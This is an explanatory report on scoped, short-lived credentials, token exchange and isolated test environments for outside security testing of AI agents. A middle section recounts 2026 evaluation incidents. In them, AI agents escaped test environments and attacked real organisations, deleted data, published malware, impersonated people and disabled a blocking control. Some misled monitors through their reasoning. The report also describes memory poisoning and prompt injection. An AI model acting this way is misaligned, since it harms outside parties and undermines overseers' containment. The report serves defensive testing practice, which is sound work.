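# Scoped, short-lived credentials and gateway access for outside security testing of AI systems

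## What outside testers of AI systems need, and what can go wrong

In outside security testing, the organisation that builds or runs an AI system lets people or software from another organisation attack, measure or audit it. The practice comes from software security, where companies have long hired specialists to break into their networks and explain how they did it. AI developers also use it to learn, ideally before release, whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Demand is growing. Six large technology companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

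Outside testers need access to the AI system, but a thief could use the same access, and it could stay open after the testers have finished. An organisation can narrow the access, monitor it, or set it to expire, but each restriction may also keep testers from finding a real weakness.

### Who the testers are

Penetration testers break into a system as a criminal would, usually by taking over one account, finding out what it can reach and moving on from there. *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (Van Tuyl, 2026) describes most commercial work on AI systems this way. Van Tuyl runs consulting at the security firm SpecterOps, whose clients mostly deploy some version of a chatbot, a web page that passes messages to a model and often connects to email, customer records or code.

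A red team imitates an adversary, but "AI red teaming" has two meanings that a buyer can easily confuse. Some people mean attacking the model itself, for instance with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around its safety training. Van Tuyl usually means attacking the whole application. The team needs different access for each. A team attacking only the model can do a good deal with an account that sends prompts, while a team attacking the application needs user accounts and a way to exercise whatever the model connects to.

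Capability evaluators measure what a model can do, especially abilities that would be dangerous if misused. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that they give the model questions or staged tasks and study its responses, and it cites one estimate that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Evaluators' access keys differ greatly in value. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, treats a key for a public model as fairly ordinary but more closely guards keys for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards.

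Some outside assessors hardly need an access key. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review of the company's worst-case tests on gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat those experiments, so OpenAI gave the reviewers its methods and results to criticise.

Automated evaluation services use software to carry out attacks. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, covers one of them, AWS Security Agent, which runs a penetration test using web addresses, login details, source code and documentation supplied by the customer. Like a human tester, the service needs access, but it runs unattended. It cannot press the button on a hardware security key when a login page requires one, so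 its login has to be protected in another way.

### What an AI system adds to the test

In an invented example, an online shop runs a support agent, a program that uses a language model to answer customers' messages and can act on them. The agent has one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds, and it keeps notes from earlier conversations. The shop rents the model from a specialist company and reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A security firm will test the agent for ten working days, with two people and one automated tool.

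To test the shop's checkout page, the firm would need little more than an address, some customer accounts and permission. The agent is harder to test, first because its behavior can vary. Van Tuyl points out that a tester may send identical text several times and get different outcomes, and so has to repeat attacks and keep careful logs. Suppose a message tricks the agent into a wrongful refund one time in 20, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of missing the flaw, and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If the automated tool carries 500 different attacks, trying each one 59 times takes 29,500 conversations.

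The shop pays the model company for every one of them. Running up someone else's bill is also a form of attack. OWASP (2026), a community project that ranks software security risks, includes it as "unbounded consumption" in its list for applications that use language models. The entry rose from tenth place to sixth in 2026, according to a summary by the security vendor Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which mentions stolen credentials as one route to such costs. A spending cap is the obvious answer, but it can spoil a measurement. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that rate limits on requests may leave evaluators with too few results for statistical significance.

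An agent with tools that falls for a test attack actually makes the call, sends the email or issues the refund, which is why AWS wants tests kept away from real resources. Fidelis Security, another vendor, gives the example of a support bot that should only look up orders but can also issue refunds, because its credential allows more than the task requires. OWASP calls the broader problem "excessive agency" and moved it from sixth place to third in 2026. The ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to a collection of 7,714 incidents. Invicti notes that the two agree on excessive agency, so its position deserves some trust. They disagree sharply about the top entry, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process. Based on the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten.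 OWASP attributes this to good defences, which is plausible, but a low count could also mean that the attacks are rare.

A test can have lasting effects on an agent that has memory. If a tester persuades the shop's agent to save a note that "customers who mention code 77 get refunds without checks", the note may still be there when a real customer contacts the shop a month later. Closing the tester's account doesn't remove it. AWS lists this kind of memory pollution as a common mistake in testing agents.

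Finally, safeguards can make it hard to tell what a model is able to do. When a model refuses a request, the tester may not know whether it lacked the ability or was stopped by its safety training or an outside filter. Capability evaluators therefore ask for the filters to be turned off, or for a "helpful-only" model, a version that will answer any request however harmful. OpenAI has given cybersecurity and biology testers models both with and without safeguards. The shop's testers probably don't need this, since they want to know what an ordinary customer could get out of the agent. Evaluators of the underlying model often do need it, and during the test they have access to something more dangerous than the public product.

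### The vocabulary of access

A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password or an API key, which is a long secret string that a program sends with each request. A token is a credential that a server issues for a limited time and purpose and checks each time someone uses it. (Model companies also use "token" to mean the fragments of text by which they bill.) Standing access stays valid whether or not anyone is using it. An API key with no end date gives standing access, so it works even when no test is running.

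Scope means the models, tools, data and actions that a credential or a test agreement allows. A credential's scope can differ from the agreement's. For example, the shop's written agreement with the security firm, called the rules of engagement, might forbid refunds above £5 while the testers' accounts let them trigger refunds of any size. The shop could complain afterwards if the testers broke the agreement, but it would need a limit in the software to block the payment.

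A test has two time limits. The engagement period is the range of dates the parties have agreed on, in this case ten working days. The token lifetime is how long one token works before the tester must get another, and it can be far shorter. If the shop issues tokens that last an hour, a thief who copies one can use it for at most an hour, whereas a stolen password valid for the whole engagement might work for two weeks.

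Revoking a credential means disabling it before it expires. To do this, the shop must know which credential to revoke. If both testers and the automated tool share a single login, the shop cannot tell from its records which of them did what, and it cannot shut one out without shutting out all three. A gateway is a server that all test traffic must pass through. It can identify each tester, limit and record what each one does, and cut any of them off.

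### How access goes wrong

A tester may abuse their access. One of the shop's testers could copy customers' addresses, or keep a refund that was meant as a demonstration. Abuse of a helpful-only model could do more harm, and Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to prepare a cyberattack. They also mention that an evaluator who works for several AI companies could unintentionally leak know-how from one to another. They infer both possibilities from the access itself, and they consider leaks by evaluators unlikely.

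There is more evidence for the risk that someone steals an honest tester's credentials. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls this credential compromise. The report, published by the British defence institute RUSI and supported by Google, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It cites a case from August 2025, when attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, a customer-service chatbot, and used them to extract large volumes of data from the Salesforce accounts of companies that had connected it. Drift was a software supplier, but an outside tester is in much the same position because it is also a trusted third party whose credentials open other organisations' systems. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR, an outside tester.

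A test can also do harm by accident. The shop's automated tool might find a message that works and repeat it 59 times, causing 59 real refunds. It might also get the agent to email real customers. The damage can spread beyond the organisation under test. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* recounts how agents in an experiment that OpenAI began in July 2026 went on to attack another company, Hugging Face. Hurel and colleagues' category of "accidental exposure" covers sensitive information that gets out through error. It doesn't include unwanted refunds and emails, probably because their subject is access to models, not to working applications. The guidance from AWS is the better source for working applications.

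Lastly, the outsider's access may last longer than the test if nobody deletes the test accounts after the ten days end and the firm sends its report. By then the passwords may be in several places, because test credentials end up in logs and even in the reports of findings, as AWS cautions. Hurel and colleagues call this access persistence and rate it a high risk where the outsider has had access to the tools around a model or to the computers that run it, though they describe their ratings as indicative. Their example is weak, because it concerns a contractor whose careless setting left a folder of documents open to the public, rather than a tester's forgotten account, and there was no sign that anyone misused the folder.

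The table below lists controls that Hurel and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues, and AWS recommend, plus a few that follow from the shop's circumstances. The controls do not correspond one to one with the failures above.

| What goes wrong | What makes it less likely | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The tester abuses the access | Vetting, a confidentiality agreement, narrow scope | A separate login for each tester, activity logs, revocation |
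| Someone hacks the tester | Multi-factor login, a security check on the testing firm before it gets access | Narrow scope, short token lifetime, a spending cap, a duty to report breaches at once |
| The test does harm by accident | An isolated copy (a separate installation with no route to real data or users), stand-ins for real tools | A limit on refunds, a gateway that can halt the test, a clean-up of the agent's memory |
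| The access outlives the test | Credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for the last day | A search for dormant accounts, alerts on any use after the end date |

Expiry, the measure that gets the most attention, does little to stop a dishonest tester on the third day of the engagement, and nothing to stop a tool from issuing 59 refunds in its first hour. An isolated copy of the system protects customers, but if it calls the model with the same key as the live system, someone who steals that key can still run up the shop's bill. Narrow scope helps in more cases than either, because it limits what the credential can be used for, no matter who holds it or for how long. It is also the restriction most likely to hide a flaw, because a tester cannot report on a tool that the credential does not give access to.

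Hurel and colleagues assign the technical controls to the developer and make most of the procedural and contractual ones a joint duty. In the shop's case, the shop would issue and expire the accounts, while the security firm would train its own staff and promptly report any break-in to its systems.

### Three views on how to let testers in

Practitioners who worry most about accidents want outsiders to attack a copy of the system. AWS, for example, says the copy should resemble the real system closely enough to give valid findings but have no path to real resources.

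A rival view is that testers should work on the live system, with narrow credentials that expire and with someone watching. Van Tuyl's account of where useful findings come from makes this view appealing. If most flaws lie in the accounts, permissions and connections around a model, a copy that simplifies those connections may not contain the flaws.

Capability evaluators tend to think the usual access is too shallow and too brief. Besides sending prompts and reading answers (black-box access), they want to examine some of a model's internals (grey-box) or all of them (white-box) under the developer's supervision. Charnock and colleagues argue for this in detail, and Anthropic is giving a team from METR access similar to what its own employees have.

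An organisation can combine these approaches. The shop could run the automated tool on a copy of the agent, where 29,500 conversations would harm no customers, then have the two people try the successful attacks on the live agent, using test accounts and a £1 refund limit. Meanwhile, the company that supplies the model might have its own evaluators examining the model's internals, under terms the shop never sees.

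## The case for testing an isolated copy instead of the live system

An agent that falls for a test attack carries it out, so AWS relies on the environment for protection rather than on the tester's care. In an ordinary penetration test, the tester chooses each step and can stop short of damage, for instance by showing that they could delete a database without deleting it. A tester attacking an agent only writes a message, and the model determines what happens next, so the tester could follow the rules of engagement and still cause damage. An attempt to get a £1 refund from the shop's agent might produce a £100 refund, or an email to every customer with an open order.

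AWS has a commercial interest in this advice. It recommends its own testing service and its own products for storing passwords, keeping logs and setting permissions, and a copy needs rented computers, which are AWS's main business. But the advice would work just as well with another supplier's tools, and AWS doesn't exaggerate the danger, rating the risk of ignoring this practice as "medium". It gives no figures on how often tests damage live systems, so the case depends on its reasoning.

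### Building the copy

The shop should first settle the scope by listing the parts of the agent, the tools and the data stores that the security firm may attack, along with what is off limits. The chat page, order lookup, refunds and the agent's notes would be in scope, while the real customer database, the payment company, the warehouse and staff email would be excluded. Without listed exclusions, a tester who finds a link to the warehouse has to guess whether to follow it.

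Next, the shop installs a second copy of the agent, with the same model and instructions but its own memory, tools and permissions. If a tester plants the note about code 77, the note stays in the copy's memory, which the shop can erase completely afterwards.

AWS allows mock or sandboxed versions of outside services wherever the test doesn't need the real connection. A mock is a stand-in that returns prepared answers. The shop's mock refund tool would record the amount and reply that the refund had gone through. A sandboxed service runs the real software without real consequences, such as a payment company's test mode that uses imaginary money. The sandbox is the better choice when the service has its own rules. If the payment company refuses to refund more than the customer paid, a mock that approves everything would lead the testers to report a £5,000 refund that the company would actually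 reject.

The testers' logins go into a vault, a service that stores secrets, gives them to approved programs and records each request. AWS's vault can hold a fixed username and password, or a small program can create a login when the test needs one. The second option is a step towards the short-lived tokens used in live testing. Each tester and the automated tool would have a separate login. The copy would also have its own key for the model company, with a spending cap, so that a runaway test can't use up the live agent's budget.

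Two kinds of barrier then keep the copy away from the live system. Network segmentation prevents machines in one part of a network from connecting to machines in another, and permission policies limit what an account can do once connected. If one barrier fails, the other can still protect the live system. If an engineer copies the live agent's settings and forgets to change the address of the refund service, the network should block the connection. If a network rule has a gap, the copy's account should lack permission to issue refunds.

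When several agents work together, AWS advises testing the links between them before testing the whole chain. If the shop's support agent sent large refunds to a second agent for approval, the testers would first send forged requests to that second agent alone, because a failure is easier to trace that way.

The test logs stay in the customer's own account, though a gateway could also collect them for each tester. After each assessment, someone reads the logs to check that the test stayed within scope and touched nothing unexpected. The shop then replaces the test credentials and checks the vault's records for unexplained use.

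AWS's steps include checking that the logs arrive, but not that the barriers hold. They also leave reading the logs until the test is over. Both omissions look worse after the incidents of 2026.

### How close the copy has to be

The main objection, which follows from Van Tuyl's experience, is that a copy may leave out the permissions and connections that contain the flaws. Suppose the shop's live agent runs under an account that an employee created two years ago, and colleagues have since given that account extra rights, including the right to export the customer list. An engineer who builds the copy will probably create a new account with only the documented rights. The testers will then report that the agent can't export the list, which is true of the copy but not of the live agent.

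The copy's data and integrations can also mislead testers. Fifty invented orders won't include the real order where an employee typed a password into the delivery notes. A mock returns service won't reproduce a flaw in the real one that shows any order to anyone who supplies its number.

AWS doesn't ask for a perfect replica, however, and its standard of "closely enough" can be read to mean that the copy needs to match only in the respects that the test examines. For the shop, that depends on the question:

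| What the shop wants to know | What the copy must share with the live agent | What can be fake |
|---|---|---|
| Can a message talk the agent into a wrongful refund? | Model version, instructions, tool descriptions, filters | The refund service, the customers, the money |
| What could an attacker reach through the agent? | Every permission and connection of the agent's account | The data at the far end |
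| Can one customer's planted note affect another customer? | The way the agent stores and retrieves notes | The notes and the customers |
| Would anyone notice 59 wrongful refunds? | Staff, alerts and the payment company's own checks | Very little |

This argument works well for the first and third questions. It also works for the second if the shop takes the copy's permissions from the live account instead of the documentation. Testing a copy can hardly answer the fourth, because the people who should notice aren't watching it.

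The reply also depends on the shop knowing in advance which similarities between the copy and the live system matter, but one reason to hire outsiders is to learn what the shop hasn't thought of. AWS offers no way to measure whether a copy is similar enough. If an attack succeeds on the copy, the testers can confirm it with a few harmless attempts on the live agent. But if every attack fails, the shop can't tell from that result alone whether the agent is safe or the copy leaves out the messy details that make the live agent vulnerable.

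Capability evaluators face a harder version of the problem, because they have to copy the environment an attacker works in. Irregular, a firm that builds security evaluations for the leading AI companies, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, since real attackers use the internet. But every connection added for realism also gives the test a way to reach someone who never agreed to take part.

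### What the test environments of 2026 could reach

Most of the year's incidents happened in evaluations where someone had told a model to act as an attacker, often with its usual misuse filters turned off. The shop's support agent has no such instructions, so these cases probably overstate the risk it poses. They are a better guide to the risk from the automated attack tool the security firm would bring.

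After OpenAI's test agents escaped their environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI labs can no longer guarantee containment. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in 141,006 test runs. Irregular had built the test environment. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the machines were online. The environment had no access to Anthropic's own sensitive systems or customer data, but it could reach other organizations' systems over the internet. In one case, Claude got into a real company's database, downloaded user data and deleted records.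 In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. In the third, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic identified all three attacks on July 24, the day after it started looking. It had already stopped its cybersecurity evaluations. The earliest attack dated from April, but Anthropic hadn't noticed any of them until then, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't detected anything.

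In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, again in an environment built by Irregular. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, and the case emerged in August while staff were gathering material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports that the model recognised that its task was impossible and tried to stop, but a faulty setting kept the stop command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the model reached its text limit. A test environment evidently needs a reliable way for the model to stop, as well as a barrier to outside systems.

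Irregular persuasively explains why it didn't find the problem in its logs. Hacking test logs mostly record hacking, so ordinary alarms go off constantly. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, and customers typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic's numbers are consistent with this. Its first three cases involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 runs. Someone who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had roughly a 6% chance of opening at least one of the six.

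Automated monitors can read everything, but a model's own account of events can mislead them. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but those that examine a model's reasoning afterwards missed the malicious software because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This is a reason not to rely on AWS's review after the test.

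The incidents also show the limits of a written scope. Anthropic's instructions didn't restrict where Claude could search, and in July the company thought that clearly stating what was in and out of bounds would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its researchers later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack, but Mythos 5 held back only when there was unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic first described the incidents as mainly operational failures, and now also blames the models' reckless behaviour and biased reasoning. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

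A fault in one evaluator's environment can affect several of its clients. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* links the evaluator Irregular to cases at OpenAI and Meta, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) links it to another at Google that happened in May and became public in September. Irregular traces the disclosures to a single scenario, in which an invented company's name matched a real website. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three cases.

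Irregular disabled the evaluation and plans to document each set-up with the customer and recheck invented names before every run. Anthropic resumed testing at the end of August, with new rules for outside testers. According to ITPro, they must use hardened environments with no internet access, monitor continuously and establish whether each task is possible. They must also let the model look for flaws in the environment beforehand, under close human supervision. This tests the barriers, which AWS's steps do not. By November, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic had temporarily stopped many of the evaluations that give models internet access.

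The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It ran the tests on its own research machines. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing people to vouch for the code, which a human maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that several attempts nearly succeeded and were stopped by people's vigilance rather than by any technical barrier.

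AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended every run within an hour. This was faster than in Anthropic's cases, where months passed, but AISI has acknowledged that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

The barriers around AISI's other systems held, and no agent tried to get through them. They protected AISI from the test, but not anyone outside. The barriers in AWS's steps similarly protect the customer, by keeping test agents away from its own production resources. The shop could follow every step and still leave its copy able to contact any website.

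AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume, with tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run and redesigned tests. Internet access now needs a specific justification. AISI is also adding checks that the intended solution works, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. Such tasks may lead models to use forbidden methods, although some of AISI's agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

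In October the target was Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Trajectory Labs, a safety research company, ran the test. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the company asked agents for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that don't exist and ordered them never to give up, to see whether they would resort to unauthorised methods. The test wasn't meant to measure hacking. The model's built-in protections were on. Trajectory Labs says the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI hasn't verified this.

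The agents could reach the live internet, and on October 20 about 40 of them began probing Epoch AI's website for administrators' logins and evaluation records. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch AI had set up, along with 487 messages, some in the names of real employees. Epoch AI spotted the activity itself, and Trajectory Labs found it by rereading transcripts and got in touch the next morning. The agents obtained no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

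The two organisations then moved the test to a local copy of the website, much as AWS would advise. On October 23 some agents worked out that the site was a copy and reached the real one anyway, and further blocks failed to keep them from its contents. The copy gave the agents another target but didn't isolate them from the original, because they still had internet access. From October 26 Epoch AI agreed to more tests with internet access and received over 65,000 further requests. Even in environments with no network, agents in all three complete runs disabled a dummy control that appeared to block the connection.

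GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on November 2. Trajectory Labs has admitted that it experimented without Epoch AI's consent and relied too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards, according to IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*. It now recommends fully isolated environments for research into this kind of misbehaviour, even when the model is publicly available and the task is unrelated to cybersecurity.

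### Closing the routes out

The Anthropic, AISI and Epoch AI incidents all began with an open route to the internet, so they provide little evidence about how well a closed environment would contain an agent. They do show that competent organisations can misjudge whether a route is open or what an agent will do with one.

Practitioners disagree about the remedy. The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring, and he defended AISI's experiment as reasonable practice. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture, who wants a true air gap, meaning no connection to any outside network. Monitoring would certainly have shortened Anthropic's delay of several months. But an alert sent after an agent has written to a stranger comes too late to protect that stranger,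 so monitoring has to be able to block actions as well as report them. An air gap avoids this problem but gives up the realism that Irregular and AISI wanted.

The shop couldn't use an air gap because its agent reaches the rented model over the internet. It could come close by blocking every outgoing connection from the copy except the one to the model company. Before testing starts, and again whenever the settings change, an engineer would try to reach an outside website, the payment company's server and the live customer database from inside the copy. Anthropic lists this kind of check among the measures that could have prevented its cases or made them less likely. The shop should also set an alert for refused connections. These would be easier to spot than the few bad actions Irregular had to pick out from thousands of runs full of legitimate attacks, because the copy has no good reason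 to contact anything but the model company.

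## The case for testing the live system with narrow credentials that expire

Closing every route out of the copy makes it safer but no more like the live agent. The shop still can't learn whether its staff would notice 59 wrongful refunds, and the testers may never find the forgotten permission to export the customer list. The shop could instead let outsiders attack the agent that real customers use, and limit the danger by giving each tester a credential that allows very little and soon expires.

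Financial regulators make the best case for testing live systems, and the engineers who write internet standards make the best case for narrow, short-lived credentials. Neither group was writing about AI agents, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to the shop.

### Why regulators insist on live systems

DORA (European Union, 2022), a law on the digital resilience of financial firms, requires the firms that regulators select to undergo a simulated attack at least every three years. The testers imitate real attackers and must work on the live systems behind the firm's critical functions. According to the Austrian financial regulator's page *DORA* (FMA), the most significant banks must hire outside testers. Firms that use their own staff must still bring in outsiders for every third test.

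The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and the reasons for them. An ordinary penetration test often examines one system in isolation, whereas a real attacker exploits a firm's people and procedures as well as its technology. The test under the regulation must also be secret, because employees who expect an attack are more alert. Only a small "control team" inside the firm knows about it. In the shop's case, a manager and an engineer might know, but the customer service staff would not. The staff's failure to notice the refunds would be one of the findings.

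The Commission lists the dangers, including crashed systems and lost or exposed data. To limit them, it has the regulator supervise every phase of the test, requires testers to have long experience, and exempts firms for which such a test isn't justified. Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks, a minimum based on experience with an existing European testing framework.

These rules show that regulators consider the danger acceptable for large, closely supervised firms. They support live testing at the shop less strongly, because its testers have less control over what happens next than a person breaking into a bank.

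The shop can also limit only the access it grants. A tester who tricks an employee out of a password can do everything that employee can. But most tests of an AI agent start with accounts that the shop provides, and it can decide exactly what those accounts allow. Providing them is similar to the "leg-up" that the Commission allows the control team to give testers who get stuck, which may be information or access to an internal system.

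### Why identity engineers want narrow, brief credentials

OAuth is a set of standards for giving one program limited access to another without handing over a password. A calendar app that reads someone's email probably uses it. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving each token only the rights its task requires, partly because a leaked token then does less harm. This advice represents the consensus of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards.

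NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the credentials that software uses, applies similar principles to AI in *What fails when AI models can use credentials during evaluation?* It warns that a model under evaluation may combine its permissions in ways nobody planned, faster than a reviewer can follow. It recommends a new credential for each evaluation run, a check on every request and automatic revocation when the run ends. It also recommends different credentials for different purposes, such as read-only access for benchmarks and a separate account for tests that involve tools.

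However, NHIMG only partly supports the case for live testing, because it would keep these credentials away from live systems by default. It acknowledges that no universal standard exists yet. It also cites its own survey, in which 59.8% of organisations saw value in short-lived credentials, but the survey measured opinion rather than how much harm such credentials prevent.

### One token from sign-in to expiry

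Suppose one of the security firm's two people starts work at 9 a.m. on Monday. The tester signs in to the shop's authorization server, the program that issues tokens, with a password and a hardware security key. The automated tool signs in with a key pair. It signs its request with a private key that stays on its machine, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key, which the shop keeps. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend this method because the shop then doesn't store any secret of the tool's that could leak.

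Next, someone at the shop approves the access. *IAM temporary delegation* (AWS, 2025) describes a feature, launched in November 2025, that handles this kind of approval between two companies. The outside company lists the permissions it wants and how long it needs them, up to 12 hours. The customer can approve the request, reject it or forward it to an administrator, and nobody can pass on a permission they don't have. AWS built the feature for installing software, and only Amazon products and approved partners can make requests, so the shop may not be able to use it for a test.

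Under temporary delegation, the outside company can use the approved hours to create a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and the role keeps working after those hours end. The customer can see the role's maximum permissions before approving the request, but has to remember to delete the role afterwards. The shop should look for this problem in any similar scheme.

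The authorization server can now issue a token for the test. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program can trade one token for another with narrower rights. The tester's program sends the token it received at sign-in, along with the service it wants to use and the rights it needs there. The server sends back a new token and its lifetime in seconds. In Jones and colleagues' worked example, the new token lasts for 60 seconds. The shop's token might last an hour and contain these details:

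- Issuer: the shop's authorization server
- Subject: test customer 4
- Actor: tester A from the security firm
- Audience: the support agent
- Scope: chat
- Expiry: 10 a.m. on Monday

The subject and the actor are recorded separately so that the logs show both the account and the person using it. Jones and colleagues call this delegation and contrast it with impersonation, in which the service sees only the account. Under impersonation, the shop's logs would show test customer 4 asking for a refund, but not which tester had typed the message. Delegation is still awkward when several systems are involved, because different kinds of token identify the actor inconsistently. McGuinness (2026) proposes a common format in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft from April.

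Lodderstedt and colleagues want the receiving service to check on every request that it is the token's intended audience and that the token's scope covers the requested action, and to refuse the request otherwise. A thief who stole a token issued for a shop's support agent could chat with the agent but couldn't open the shop's payroll system.

So far, though, the token works for anyone who has a copy. Engineers call this a bearer token. If the tester pastes it into a report, everyone who reads the report within the hour can use it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, explain how to bind a token to its holder:

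1. The tester's program creates a key pair and proves to the authorization server that it has the private key.
2. The server issues a token that works only with that key pair.
3. With each request, the program sends a newly signed proof that covers the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The receiving service checks that the signature matches the key behind the token.

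Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it, because they can't sign the next proof. Binding doesn't help if a thief controls the tester's software, because the thief can use that software to sign proofs. The thief could even sign proofs with future dates and save them for later, unless each proof must include an unpredictable value that the server has just supplied.

Fett and colleagues prefer binding over audience limits, which they say many organisations have found too cumbersome. Lodderstedt and colleagues, an overlapping group, recommend both but note that audience limits require a separate token for each service. The shop's test involves only a few services, so the extra tokens shouldn't be much trouble.

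The token expires at 10 a.m. The authorization server can also issue a refresh token, a second credential that the program trades for new access tokens, so that the tester doesn't have to sign in every hour. A refresh token is more useful to a thief than an access token because it covers everything the tester may do and can be used to get new tokens repeatedly. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore want the server either to bind it to the tester's program or to replace it at every use, which they call rotation.

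With rotation, the server can usually detect a theft. Suppose a thief copies the refresh token and uses it. The server gives the thief a replacement and cancels the original. When the tester's program later presents the cancelled original, the server can detect that two parties have had the same token. It can't tell which one is the tester, so it cancels the replacement too, and the tester has to sign in again.

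This works only if the tester presents the old token again, which may never happen if the theft occurs at 5 p.m. on the last Friday of the test. Lodderstedt and colleagues also recommend that unused refresh tokens expire, but this one won't expire that way because the thief is using it. The authorization server therefore needs to refuse all renewals after the last day of the engagement. Alternatively, the shop could do without refresh tokens, which servers don't normally issue when a program trades one temporary token for another.

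### What the scope of an AI test includes

For an ordinary web service, the scope is mainly a list of services and actions. An AI agent needs several further limits. They include whether the tester can see the model's reasoning, the working that some models write out before they answer. One of the two human testers might get the following access to the shop's live agent:

| Part of the scope | Setting | Reason |
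|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version customers use, unchanged throughout the test | Repeated attempts should all reach the same model |
| Tools | Order lookup, and refunds of up to £1 | A £1 refund demonstrates the flaw as well as a £100 one |
| Customer data | Ten test accounts with invented orders | Real customers haven't agreed to take part |
| Safeguards | On | Customers can't turn them off |
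| Visible reasoning | Hidden | Customers can't see it |
| Request rate | 60 conversations an hour | The tester can repeat an attack 59 times within an hour |
| Spending | £100 a day, including refunds and model charges | This limits the damage from a thief or a faulty script |

A capability evaluator would want the safeguards off and the reasoning visible, but would have no use for the refund tool.

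The automated tool needs a higher request rate. At 60 conversations an hour, its 29,500 conversations would take 492 hours, or more than 61 eight-hour days. To finish within the ten working days, it would have to run about 370 an hour, or fewer if it also ran overnight. If the model company's keys can't enforce limits this specific, the shop can issue virtual keys through a gateway.

The tester's token can't enforce the refund limit by itself, because the agent issues the refund through its own account. A tester whose token allows only chat can still ask for £100, and if the agent agrees, the refund service receives a request from the agent with all of the agent's rights.

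Token exchange is one solution. In Jones and colleagues' example, a service that receives a user's token exchanges it for a narrower one before it contacts the next service. The support agent could do the same, so that the refund service would receive a request on behalf of test customer 4 and refuse anything over £1. But if the agent normally uses one powerful account for everybody, this change would hide the flaw the testers are looking for. They might report that the agent can't refund a stranger's order, even though it can when ordinary customers use it.

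A better design would leave the agent's account unchanged and put the limit in the refund service. The service would recognise test conversations by an identifier, record the amount the agent tried to refund and pay no more than £1. The testers could then report the attempted £100 refund as a real flaw. Order lookup could similarly record any attempt to open a real customer's order and return nothing.

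A tester can also end up with unintended rights by requesting access to several services in one token. In token exchange, every right in a request applies to every service in it. A request for "read" and "write" at both the order lookup and refund services includes the right to change orders, even if the tester only wanted to read orders and write refunds. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

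### The two clocks

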